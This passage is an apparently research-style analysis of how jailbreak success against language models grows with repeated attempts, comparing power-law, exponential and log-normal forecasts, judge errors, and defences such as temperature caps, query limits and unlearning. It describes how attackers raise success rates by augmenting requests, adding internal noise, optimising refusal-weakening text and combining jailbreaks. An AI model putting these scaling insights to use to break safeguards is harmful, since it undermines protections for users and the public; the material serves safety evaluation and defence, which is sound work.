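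A tester with a fixed total number of attempts can do better by covering more requests and trying each one fewer times. In simulations with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely by making about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. But this approach relies heavily on the Beta assumption, because ten attempts reveal almost nothing about a request with p = 1 in 10,000. The forecast for such requests comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

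### The errors mostly point the same way

SABER underestimated ASR in nine of the 12 combinations and overestimated it in two. In the first row of the table, about 23% of requests were still unbroken after 100 attempts. SABER forecast that 10.6% would still be unbroken after 1,000, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.33 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. The actual figure was 7.4%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.49.

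Feng and colleagues acknowledge the bias but do not settle its cause. The assumed Beta distribution passed their statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations. Hughes and colleagues saw similar signs. Their forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models, and the line for GPT-4o bent slightly downwards on the log-log graph. If the failure rate falls more steeply at large N than at small N, a forecast from a short test will make a model look safer than it is.

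A floor would cause the opposite error. Feng and colleagues describe extending their method to cases where a share π of requests has p = 0, so that ASR levels off at 1 − π. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran fit a saturating exponential, which also levels off, to the success of four kinds of attack against the computing power used. A short test can't show whether a floor exists, because 100 failures look the same whether p is zero or one in 100,000.

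### An exponential term

Halder and colleagues propose a different change to the law. They find that under strong attacks on weaker models the failure rate follows

AFR@N ≈ C · N^(−ν) · exp(−μN),

where ν plays the part of b. When μ = 0, this is the ordinary power law. When μ is positive, the exponential factor eventually takes over.

The extra factor appears if the attack gives every request at least some minimum chance of success, p_min. The chance that an attempt fails, 1 − p, is then at most 1 − p_min, so it can be written as (1 − p_min)q, where q is between 0 and 1. The chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p_min)^N q^N. The first factor is the exponential, with μ = −log(1 − p_min), which is roughly p_min when p_min is small. Because q still varies between requests and can come arbitrarily close to 1, the average of q^N falls as a power law, by the tail theorem.

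A small μ is easy to miss. Multiplying the typical curve 2N^(−0.3) by an exponential factor with μ = 0.001 lowers the failure rate at 100 attempts from 0.50 to 0.45, a difference that a benchmark of 159 requests could hardly detect. At 1,000 attempts, the factor lowers the failure rate from 0.25 to 0.09. At 10,000, it lowers the share of requests still unbroken from 13% to about six in a million.

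Halder and colleagues used two automated methods to find text that weakens a model's refusals, then added it to the requests and sampled many answers. Without this text, the results followed a power law. With it, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B bent sharply downwards, but the curve for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a straight line. They report qualitatively similar behaviour in models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) and on two collections of harmful requests.

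They also derive both kinds of curve from a simplified model of text generation, borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets. In this model, a short piece of added text acts like a weak magnetic field and produces a power law, while a long piece acts like a strong field and produces the exponential term. The model shows how a minimum chance of success could arise, but its tokens can take only two values, so it provides little evidence about whether real language models have one.

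### An exponent that keeps rising

Marco Biroli argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent rises with N. He proposes that this happens because p follows a log-normal distribution across requests, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than any power law.

As an invented example, suppose the bell curve is centred on p = 1 in 1,000 and has a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The table compares it with a power law that has an exponent of 0.3 and the same share of requests below 1 in 1,000.

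| Requests with p below | Log-normal | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 25% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.13% | 6.3% |

Under the power law, the share in each row is half the one above it. Under the log-normal distribution, the shares fall by a factor of 3, then 7, then 17, so each tenfold increase in attempts breaks a larger fraction of what is left. The local exponent, which is the slope of the log-log curve at a given N, rises roughly in proportion to log N.

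Biroli tested this on two small open models from Alibaba, the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, using 400 requests from AdvBench, another public collection. Most of the augmentations were random noise added to the numbers that represent each word inside the model. The main experiment used 100 augmented versions of each request and 300 answers to each version. A separate run used 10,000 augmented versions, with one answer each, to check forecasts made from the first 100.

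On the 7-billion-parameter model, the local exponent rose throughout the range where no single request accounted for more than half of the remaining failures. The third column gives Biroli's prediction for the HarmBench classifier's labels, and the last column measurements with a second judge, IBM's Granite Guardian.

| N | Measured, HarmBench classifier | Predicted, HarmBench classifier | Measured, Granite Guardian |
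|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

The local exponent would rise somewhat even if the original law were right, because AFR falls less steeply than −log(ASR) while many requests remain unbroken. But Biroli's fit of the original formula to the first 100 augmentations gave local exponents of only 0.13 to 0.28 over this range, far below the measured 0.65.

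If a tester extended the curve at the slope measured at 100 attempts with the HarmBench classifier, they would forecast a 2.3-fold fall in the share of unbroken requests by 3,000 attempts. The measured exponents imply a fall of about 4.6-fold.

Biroli's forecasts up to 10,000 attempts were more accurate than those of the rival methods. With the HarmBench classifier's labels, his forecasts of the share of requests left unbroken were typically off by a factor of 1.04 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one. Forecasts from the Beta distribution were off by factors of 1.5 and 1.7, and those from a power law by 2.6 and 1.6. Biroli's method also beat the Beta distribution when fitted to half of the requests and used to forecast the other half.

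The forecasts did not save any queries, however. They used only 100 augmented versions of each request, but they drew on all 300 answers to each version. That made 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as in the run they were forecasting. The experiment is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but a tester who can collect only 100 answers per request would have far less information.

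The results also come from a narrow range of models. Biroli fitted the theory to five open models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters, but ran 10,000 attempts on only two of them, both from the same family. A customer of a hosted model can't add noise to its internal numbers. Biroli found that the theory also described ordinary changes to the letters of a request, but tested these on only one model, with 100 requests and 100 altered versions of each. Results on a second collection of 200 requests did not distinguish between the laws under stricter labels, because at least 86 of the requests never succeeded and all the methods forecast about equally well.

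### Can both accounts be right?

Biroli attributes the exponential stretch to the limited number of requests in a benchmark, because the hardest request eventually dominates the average. To check this, Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the common curve until its hardest request dominated the subset's average, which happened later in larger subsets.

This explains an exponential stretch at the very end of an attack, such as when one request out of 400 is left and AFR is about 0.25%. A single hard request can't explain a curve that turns exponential while many requests are still unbroken. For example, it can't explain the slight bend in GPT-4o's curve, because 17 or 18 of the 159 requests were still unbroken when that run ended. A rising exponent or a small p_min could explain that bend.

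The two accounts are compatible in principle because they mostly concern different attacks. Halder and colleagues see the exponential term when they attack a weak model with carefully optimised text, but the power law persists when the attack is weak or the model is strong. Biroli's theory covers random augmentations and explicitly excludes attacks that refine their text step by step, including the methods Halder and colleagues used. Carefully optimised text could raise every request's p above some minimum even if random augmentations never do.

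The two explanations predict different results for larger sets of requests. An experiment could apply one of the optimised attacks to a single model, using sets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 requests of the same kind. If the attack creates a minimum p, μ should be roughly the same for each set. If the exponential stretch comes from the size of the set, it should start later in larger sets. The runs would have to be long enough to break almost all the requests, and people would have to check the successes on the hardest ones, because a judge's mistakes can look exactly like a minimum p.

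For hosted frontier models, no published data settle the question.

### False successes add up

If a judge wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless answers, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful. With 50 attempts per request, the measured ASR would be about 39.5% even if the model never produced a harmful answer. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, the measured ASR would be 63% after 10,000 attempts.

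Across the whole curve, such errors multiply AFR by (1 − f)^N. This has the same form as the exponential term of Halder and colleagues, with μ close to f, so a graph alone can't show whether the exponential comes from the attack or from the judge. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the judge. A constant error rate would probably not explain their results, because it would also bend the curves measured without added text once N was large enough. But optimised text can produce garbled answers, and a judge may misread those more often.

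A judge that misses real successes distorts the curve less. If it detects a fixed fraction s of the harmful answers, every p is multiplied by s, as if the attacker had made only s · N attempts. Under a power law, this raises the offset but does not change the exponent. With b = 0.3, a judge that detects 30% of harmful answers makes the failure rate look about 1.4 times as high as it is.

When Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly sent unaltered requests to Llama 2-7B, the measured ASR depended heavily on the choice of judge. After 100 attempts, it was 100% when they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, 80% with a classifier trained on human preferences, and 50% with a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. An informal reading by one of the researchers put it at about 42%. With a single attempt per request, the ASR was 0% under all three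 automated methods, so the choice of judge also changed how fast the measured risk grew.

Biroli checked the judges more formally by hand-labelling 500 answers from the smaller Qwen model without seeing the judges' verdicts, then excluding 37 unclear ones. Only 14% of the answers that Granite Guardian had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier and 88% for answers that both had flagged. The HarmBench classifier was stricter but missed more harmful answers, catching 30% of those flagged by at least one judge, compared with 85% for Granite Guardian.

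The errors were worst on the hardest requests, which matter most for the tail. Of 97 answers that only Granite Guardian had flagged on the 20 hardest requests, Biroli judged just two to be harmful. Granite Guardian flagged about 1.4% of all answers to these requests, which is enough to flag at least one answer to almost any request within a few hundred attempts. Its results alone would therefore have shown the attack eventually succeeding on every request. The early exponential stretch in that model's curve is due more to the judge than to the model.

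Both judges also missed some harmful answers. Biroli found three in a sample of 96 answers that both had passed. If 3% of the about 3.8 million answers that both passed were harmful, the judges missed more than 100,000, several times the number they correctly flagged. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, and Biroli counted partial and degraded answers as harmful. Still, the true p may be well above the value measured with either judge.

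Requiring two judges to agree removes many false successes but misses more real ones. Having people check every flag, as Hughes and colleagues did, is more reliable, provided the attack continues after a rejected flag. Checking a random sample of flagged answers takes less work, but the tester should sample the hardest requests separately, because their error rate can be much higher than the average across all requests.

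### What published results leave out

Many evaluations don't report enough to support a forecast. *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) lists mixing single-attempt with many-attempt attacks and lacking manual checks among the common faults in safety testing. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve that plots requests broken against number of attempts. They also recommend sending the unaltered requests as many times as the attack is allowed to try, to separate the effect of the attack from that of asking again.

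Among the large developers, Anthropic comes closest to publishing such a curve, but even its prompt-injection figures support only very loose forecasts. Two very different models of the risk would give exactly the rounded rates that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.1 at 1, 10 and 15 attempts:

| Assumption | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario has p = 0.07% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 50% |
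| 1.6% of scenarios have p = 6%, the rest p = 0 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

In the first case, a persistent attacker would break half of the scenarios within 1,000 attempts. In the second, Anthropic could find and fix nearly all of the weaknesses after a short test. Neither is likely to be exactly right, but the published averages aren't enough to distinguish them.

The number of successes on each scenario would help a great deal in telling the two cases apart. The second case would be more likely if the few successes at 15 attempts were concentrated in the same scenarios, with several in each, and the first would be more likely if attacks had succeeded more than once in hardly any scenario. Feng and colleagues have released a software package that uses these counts to forecast ASR at a chosen number of attempts, with a confidence interval. The interval covers uncertainty in the fitted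 α but assumes that the Beta distribution is right, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the exponent will keep rising beyond the tested range.

A provider could publish such counts without revealing any prompts or harmful answers. The counts would be useful for forecasting only if testers continued for a fixed number of attempts after the first success and reported the judge's error rate on the requests that took the most attempts to break.

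## What makes a defence change the exponent instead of the offset?

A defence that acts on single attempts can change the attack curve only by changing p. The tail theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues shows where to look for the effect, because the exponent depends only on requests whose p is close to zero. If AFR falls as A · N^(−b), the share of requests with p below a small number x is about

K · x^b,

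where K is proportional to A. Four rules follow from this in a few lines of algebra. They are derivations, not experimental findings, and the first two assume that p really has a power-law tail.

### Dividing p and squaring it

Suppose a defence divides every p by the same number c. A request's new p is below x if its old p was below c · x, so the share of requests with p below x becomes K · (cx)^b, or c^b · K · x^b. The exponent is still b, and the offset is c^b times as high. After N attempts, an attacker is as likely to have succeeded against the defended model as against the undefended one after N/c, so the attacker can cancel the defence by making c times as many attempts.

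Now suppose the defence raises every p to a power g greater than 1. The new value, p^g, is below x if p was below x^(1/g), so the share becomes K · x^(b/g). This lowers the exponent from b to b/g, so squaring p halves it. The exponent changes because squaring protects hard requests more than easy ones. It divides a p of 10% by 10 and a p of 1 in 10,000 by 10,000.

A defence squares p if the attacker has to succeed twice, independently and with the same chance each time, as in some voting schemes. A second check that lets through one harmful answer in 100, whatever the request, only divides p by 100.

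The table shows how a hundredfold cut and squaring each change the typical curve, AFR@N = 2N^(−0.3). Squaring changes it to about 2.08N^(−0.15). The coefficient rises slightly because the gamma function in the theorem depends on b.

| Attempts per request | AFR, no defence | AFR, p divided by 100 | AFR, p squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
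| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The two defended curves cross near 7,700 attempts. Both defences reduce a p of 1% to 1 in 10,000. Squaring lowers p more than the hundredfold cut does for requests that started below 1%, and less for those that started above it. After a million attempts, twice as many requests remain safe with squaring as with the hundredfold cut.

A better exponent therefore matters only if attackers can make enough attempts to reach the crossing point. That point rises with the square of the cut in p, so against a thousandfold cut, squaring would not become the stronger defence until about 770,000 attempts. A provider that can reliably hold attackers to a few thousand attempts per request should prefer a large cut in p to a modest improvement in the exponent.

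### Floors and caps

If a defence reduces p to zero for a share π of requests, the line on the log-log graph flattens at π, however steep it was before.

The benefit of a floor at a realistic number of attempts depends on which requests it protects. In the typical curve, the hardest tenth of requests have a p below about 1 in 31,000. Setting p to zero for those requests raises AFR at 10,000 attempts only from 12.6% to 13.3%, because most of them would have withstood that many attempts anyway. Setting it to zero for the easiest tenth instead raises AFR to 22.6%. The eventual floor is 10% in both cases.

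Training a model to refuse can't by itself make p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, exactly zero. At any temperature above zero, the sampling formula gives every token some probability, so every harmful answer has some probability too. But a tiny p is enough in practice. If p is one in a billion, an attacker who makes a million attempts has about a 0.1% chance of success.

A cap on N changes neither the exponent nor the offset, but limits how far along the curve the attacker can go. With a cap of 3,000 attempts per request, 18% of requests in the example stay unbroken without any other defence, and 72% with the hundredfold cut in p. When p is small, survival depends only on the product Np, so dividing N by 100 has the same effect as dividing p by 100, and doing both has the effect of a ten-thousandfold cut in either. A rule that bans an account after a set number of failures is also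 a cap, as long as the attacker can't open another account.

### Slopes and intercepts across models

Providers have put most of their effort into training the model itself, and differences between trained models give some indication of whether that effort changes the exponent or the offset. Hughes and colleagues reported similar slopes but varying intercepts across models, which suggests that differences in training mostly moved the offset, as dividing p would.

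Their measurements for text attacks allow a more direct check.

| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

If one model's p were a fixed fraction of another's on every request, an attacker would need the same multiple of attempts at every level of success. This is roughly true of OpenAI's two models, as GPT-4o takes three to five times as many attempts as GPT-4o Mini over the whole range. The multiple varies more between companies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet takes about 2.5 times as many attempts as GPT-4o to reach an ASR of 50%, but almost six times as many to reach 78%.

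Over a long attack, differences in the fitted exponents matter more than differences in the fitted intercepts, even though the slopes look similar on the graph. By 10,000 attempts, the gap between the highest and lowest exponents separates those two models by a factor of about nine in −log(ASR), while the spread in the intercepts accounts for a factor of only 2.4.

None of this isolates the effect of safety training, because the six models also differ in size, in training data and probably in how well they read scrambled text. A model that can't read a disguised request won't answer it. A cleaner test would compare versions of one model that differ only in how much safety training they had.

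### The average barrier and its spread

*Escaping Alignment* comes closest to such a test. Biroli describes each request by an effective barrier, −log p, so a p of 1% is a barrier of 4.6 and a p of 1 in 10,000 is a barrier of 9.2. Each model has an average barrier and a spread around it. Dividing every p by c adds log c to every barrier, which raises the average but doesn't change the spread. Raising every p to a power g multiplies both the average and the spread by g.

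The table converts Biroli's fits back into probabilities. A spread factor of 2 means that a request one standard deviation harder than the median request has half the median request's p.

| Model | Average barrier | Median p | Spread of barriers | Spread factor for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.72 | 49% | 0.32 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.40 | 1.2% | 1.76 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.07 | 4.6% | 0.55 | 1.7 |
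| Gemma-2-9B-it | 3.03 | 4.8% | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.75 | 6.4% | 1.89 | 6.6 |

The averages are a poor guide to which instruction-tuned model is safest, because Biroli chose the attack strength separately for each one to get a median p of a few per cent. But the two Qwen2.5-7B models faced the same amount of noise. The base model was trained to predict text, not to follow or refuse instructions. The Instruct version's average barrier is 6.1 times as high as the base model's, and its spread is 5.5 times as wide.

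If training had divided every p by the same number, the spread would have stayed at 0.32. The result looks much more like raising p to the fifth or sixth power, which would lower the exponent. But the fits don't show whether the same requests stayed hard, so the result could also come from a very uneven cut unrelated to how hard each request was before. Part of the widening is also unavoidable, because the base model complied about half of the time and barriers can't spread very far when most of them are close to zero.

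This evidence comes from one pair of models, but it counts against the idea that safety training only moves the offset. Both findings may be right if the first rounds of safety training create most of the tail of hard requests and later differences between trained models mostly shift it.

Under Biroli's log-normal law, the distinction between exponent and offset is less sharp. Dividing p by c still shifts the whole curve to the right, so the attacker needs c times as many attempts. But because the curve steepens as N grows, this shift also lowers its slope at any given N.

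### Is a wide spread worth having?

Biroli argues that a wide spread makes a model safer at large N and weaker at small N. Llama and Gemma illustrate this well because their median p is similar and Biroli tested both the same way, with 100 requests, 40 noisy versions of each request and 32 answers to each version. Their fitted averages and spreads imply the failure rates below.

| Attempts | Gemma (narrow spread) | Llama (wide spread) |
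|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.015 |

With a single attempt, Llama fails on three times as many requests as Gemma. But after 100 attempts, more than three times as many requests remain unbroken on Llama as on Gemma, because some of Llama's barriers are far above average. The tradeoff, in Biroli's words, is "sacrificing a few 'easy to reach' low barriers".

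The trade doesn't depend on the log-normal law, since it also appears with the typical power-law curve. Suppose one defence divides every p by about 316, while another divides a random half of them by 10 and the rest by 10,000. The two cuts are equal on average on a logarithmic scale. After 10,000 attempts, the even cut leaves 71% of requests unbroken and the uneven cut leaves at most 63%. After a million attempts, the even cut leaves 18% and the uneven cut leaves 28%. The exponent is 0.3 with either defence, because a cut unrelated to difficulty changes only the offset.

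The measured spreads may be too narrow, because a judge's false alarms on the hardest requests make the barriers look closer together than they are. When Biroli rescored the answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the stricter HarmBench classifier, the spread factor rose from 1.7 to 3.2. When both judges had to agree, it was about 4. Only the more lenient judge scored Gemma's and Llama's answers, so Gemma's narrow spread may be partly an artefact.

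It is also unclear how a provider would widen the spread on purpose. Biroli notes that Meta tuned Llama on a fixed set of ranked answers, while Google tuned Gemma with reinforcement learning on the model's own output, but two models are too few to tell whether the method made the difference.

More importantly, AFR weights every request equally, even though some harms are worse than others. A provider might let a few requests for insults succeed in exchange for very high barriers elsewhere, but it would not let even one request for a working biological weapon succeed. A wide spread that arises by accident could leave either kind of request with a low barrier.

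Suppose a provider has 20 requests that its model must never answer, and an attacker makes 10,000 attempts at each. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in a million for every request, the chance of at least one success is about 18%. If one in a million is only the median p across requests, and the spread factor is ten, the chance is about 74%. Most of the risk comes from the easiest request on the list, and very low values of p for the others do not offset it.

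A wide spread also helps the defender only late in an attack. In the comparison of Llama and Gemma, the curves cross somewhere between 10 and 100 attempts, when the attacker has already broken more than half of the requests. A provider should want a high barrier on every one of its most dangerous requests, with as little spread below it as possible. For mild harms, only the average may matter, so the trade could be worthwhile. Control over which requests end up in the tail would help most.

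### Removing the knowledge

Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. A provider could instead try to remove that knowledge, so that the model couldn't reveal it however often it complied. If that worked completely, it would create a floor.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried a version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks. It had reason to look beyond refusals, because NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the previous model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits when British and American government evaluators asked it to. That model was Kimi K3.

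Moonshot's attempt to cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills had a modest effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Even if all the extra failures were permanent, the cuts would have put less than a tenth of the tasks beyond the reach of retries. If the tasks only became harder, and the failure rate fell as a power of the number of attempts with an exponent of 0.3, an attacker could make up for the doubling with ten times as many attempts.

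Removal did so little here partly because finding and exploiting a flaw draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot meant to preserve. Constantin also reports that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training on top, and leaving material out of later training doesn't erase what a model learned earlier. Moonshot's stated goal was also narrower than a floor, since it only wanted to avoid releasing weights that would go beyond what freely available models can already do. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7%, so K3.1 Pro stayed within that limit.

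Making a model less able can still change the exponent. In the maths results Schaeffer and colleagues analysed, the exponent rose steadily with size across seven models in the Pythia family, from 0.194 for the smallest to 0.370 for the largest. Their fits imply that within 10,000 attempts the smallest solves about 26% of the problems and the largest about 87%. A small model differs from one with a specific gap in its knowledge, but the comparison suggests that missing ability lowers success rates most on the hardest problems.

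Removing knowledge after training, known as unlearning, also has a weakness that most tests miss, because they run at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token. *Leak@k* (2025) samples answers at random instead, and concludes that unlearned models have not really forgotten. Once such a model happens to produce the first sensitive token, the next ones become much more likely. If the first token has a 1% chance and the rest follow almost automatically, p is close to 1%, but a test at temperature 0 would never reveal it.

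A model that doesn't know the answer also differs from one that refuses because it may produce many wrong answers for every right one, and the attacker has to tell them apart. An attacker looking for a software exploit can run each candidate, but one who needs a laboratory to check each answer can't do that thousands of times. Removing knowledge is therefore likely to do more against biological weapons than against hacking, even where it lowers p by the same factor.

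### Attackers move the curve too

Conversely, an attack that multiplies every p by a constant shifts the curve to the left and cancels a defence that divided p by the same constant. Hughes and colleagues combined their random augmentations with another known jailbreak, which on its own worked on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The combination reached an ASR of 74% in 274 attempts, while augmentations alone had needed about 6,000. An attacker who finds a similar improvement can undo a twentyfold cut in p without sending any extra queries. For spoken requests to the two Gemini models, the combination reduced the number of attempts needed by an average factor of 222.

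A defence that works well against one version of an attack can fail badly against a slightly different one. Hughes and colleagues' attack on Cygnet succeeded on 5% of requests before they changed its system prompt and 67% afterwards. Cygnet's safeguard interrupted the model in 90% of the answers their grader flagged, but often after the model had already produced something harmful.

Attackers can also raise the exponent. Hughes and colleagues found a much steeper slope when they augmented requests than when they simply repeated them. The tail of p may explain the difference. If an attacker repeats a single text, every attempt has that text's p, which may be almost zero. If the attacker changes the text every time, the chance of success is the average p over all the versions, which is close to zero only if nearly every version has almost no chance of working. Averaging removes many of the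 near-zero values, which thins the tail.

In Biroli's fits for a typical request to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the attacker's chance of success varies so much between noisy versions of the request that repeating one random version gives an exponent of only about 0.12. At that exponent, ten thousand times as many attempts would cut the chance of failure about threefold. With a fresh version each time, the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

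Stronger noise also narrowed the spread of barriers. On the smaller Qwen model, doubling the noise from the lowest level Biroli tried raised the median p from 0.1% to 4.5% and reduced the spread factor from 5 to 1.7. Multiplying every p by the same factor would have left the spread unchanged, so the hardest requests must have become easier by the largest factor. Some of the narrowing may again be due to the lenient judge. Raising the noise beyond double the lowest level stopped helping the attack because the model's answers became less coherent.

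The optimised text that Halder and colleagues tested on weaker models goes further still, because it seems to give every request a minimum chance of success. If so, the probability that all of an attacker's attempts fail eventually falls towards zero faster than any power law as the attempts increase.

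## Does less randomness in the model's answers help?

An attacker who keeps retrying benefits from randomness in both the model's sampling and the attacker's own changes to the wording. A provider can remove most of the sampling randomness by lowering the temperature, but it can't stop an attacker from varying the text.

### Repetition and variation at temperature 0

Hughes and colleagues sent each text request 500 times at temperature 0 without altering it. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed flat on every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a request that failed once nearly always kept failing. In a separate test, they ran the full attack at temperature 0, with a new augmentation on each of up to 10,000 attempts. ASR was lower than at temperature 1, by 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) to 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro).

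On Gemini 1.5 Pro, ASR fell from about 50% at temperature 1 to 22% at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the attack had passed 22% before its 500th attempt, so the attacker needed at least 20 times as many attempts at temperature 0 to reach the same ASR. On Claude 3 Opus, the attacker needed less than 1.4 times as many. These are rough estimates from the ends of single runs, but a setting whose effect varies this much between models is not a dependable defence.

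The pattern was similar for images, but temperature made a larger difference for spoken requests. Hughes and colleagues suspect that the audio models filter their input heavily, which would reduce the effect of the augmentations and make the attack's success depend more on random sampling.

Hughes and colleagues took the prompts that had produced a harmful answer and sent each one another 100 times to see how much its success depended on the wording. The table shows how often these prompts worked again.

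| Target model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

The averages are 29% at temperature 1 and 33% at temperature 0. (The paper's caption gives 32% and 47%, which don't match its own figures.)

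Hughes and colleagues present these rates as evidence that successful prompts are unreliable. But the rates are also far higher than they would be if all wordings of a request were equally likely to work, since a prompt that had worked once would then do no better than a new one. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompts that had worked once worked again 46% of the time, whereas the fitted attack curve implies that a first augmented attempt succeeds about 3% of the time, or about 4% on the requests that the attack eventually broke.

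Much of the attacker's luck therefore comes from finding a wording that the model is already quite likely to answer harmfully. Lowering the temperature doesn't reliably make such a wording safe. At temperature 0, most of the successful prompts either worked every time or never worked again.

### How temperature enters the curve

*Escaping Alignment* gives a formula that separates the two kinds of chance. For a single altered version of a request, Biroli writes the chance that one answer is harmful as

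p = c · exp(−η/T),

where T is the temperature. The ceiling c depends only on the request. The hurdle η is zero or more and varies from one version to the next. Biroli assumes that hurdles follow an exponential distribution with rate β, so low hurdles are the most common, and a larger β means that fewer versions have high ones.

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the factor exp(−η), which is the ratio of p to its ceiling c. For a typical request to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, c is about 12%. A version with p = 6% is at half the ceiling, so it falls to a quarter of the ceiling, or 3%. A version with p = 0.12% is at a hundredth of the ceiling, so it falls to a ten-thousandth, or 0.0012%. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces p by a much larger factor for versions where p was already low.

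Lowering the temperature makes repeats much less useful to an attacker who picks one version at random and repeats it. The share of versions with p below some small x is the chance that η exceeds T · log(c/x), which is (x/c)^(βT). By the same argument as in the tail theorem, the chance that every repeat fails falls as a power law in the number of repeats, with an exponent βT that is proportional to the temperature. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the typical exponent drops from 0.12 at temperature 1 to 0.06 at temperature 0.5, so ten times as many repeats lower the chance of failure by 13% instead of 25%. At temperature 0, the exponent would be zero, which fits the flat lines that Hughes and colleagues saw.

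An attacker who changes the wording every time gets the average of p over all versions instead:

average p = c · βT/(1 + βT).

Most of this average comes from versions with low hurdles, which temperature affects least. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 divides the average by (2 + β)/(1 + β), which is always less than 2. With Biroli's fitted medians, the attacker needs about 1.9 times as many attempts on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1.3 times as many on Gemma-2-9B. Lowering the temperature mainly changes the offset, though it also changes the slope a little because β varies between requests. In the typical curve, AFR@N = 2N^(−0.3), dividing p by 1.9 raises the share of requests still unbroken after 10,000 attempts from 13% to 15%.

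Biroli tested the formula by repeating the experiment at temperatures of 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, using the same altered versions as at temperature 1. The fitted ceilings and hurdles hardly changed. When Biroli used the formula and the data from temperature 1 to predict success at the other four, the errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than with a simpler rule that raises the whole of p to the power 1/T. In a smaller run with 30 requests, the average chance of success was 3.1% at temperature 0.5, 5.6% at 1 and 9.8% at 1.5. The 1.8-fold drop from temperature 1 to 0.5 is close to the 1.7-fold drop that the formula gives for a typical request to that model.

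The test covered 100 requests to a single model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The altered versions came from noise inside the model. Granite Guardian was the judge, and most of its flags turned out to be false. No run used a temperature below 0.5, and the formula can't hold all the way to zero. It implies that p approaches zero as T does, but the attack on Claude 3 Opus lost little effectiveness at T = 0.

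The likely reason is that lowering the temperature makes the most probable answer even more likely, whatever that answer is. Suppose a single token decides whether the model complies, and for one lucky wording it complies 80% of the time at temperature 1. It would comply 94% of the time at temperature 0.5 and every time at temperature 0. Under Biroli's formula, by contrast, a lower temperature can never raise p.

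In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 unaltered harmful requests to four open models at four temperatures, and also found that a lower temperature isn't always safer. The models complied least often (3.0% of the time) at the highest temperature, 1. Larsen cautions that this may only reflect less coherent answers at that temperature.

### Temperature caps and fixed seeds

A provider that caps the temperature at 0.5 should therefore expect to slow a persistent attacker by at most a factor of two, if Biroli's formula holds for its model. The cap would also give honest users less variety. This would affect writers who want several different drafts, and anyone who samples many solutions to a hard problem and keeps the one that passes a check, as in the maths experiment with 10,000 attempts per problem.

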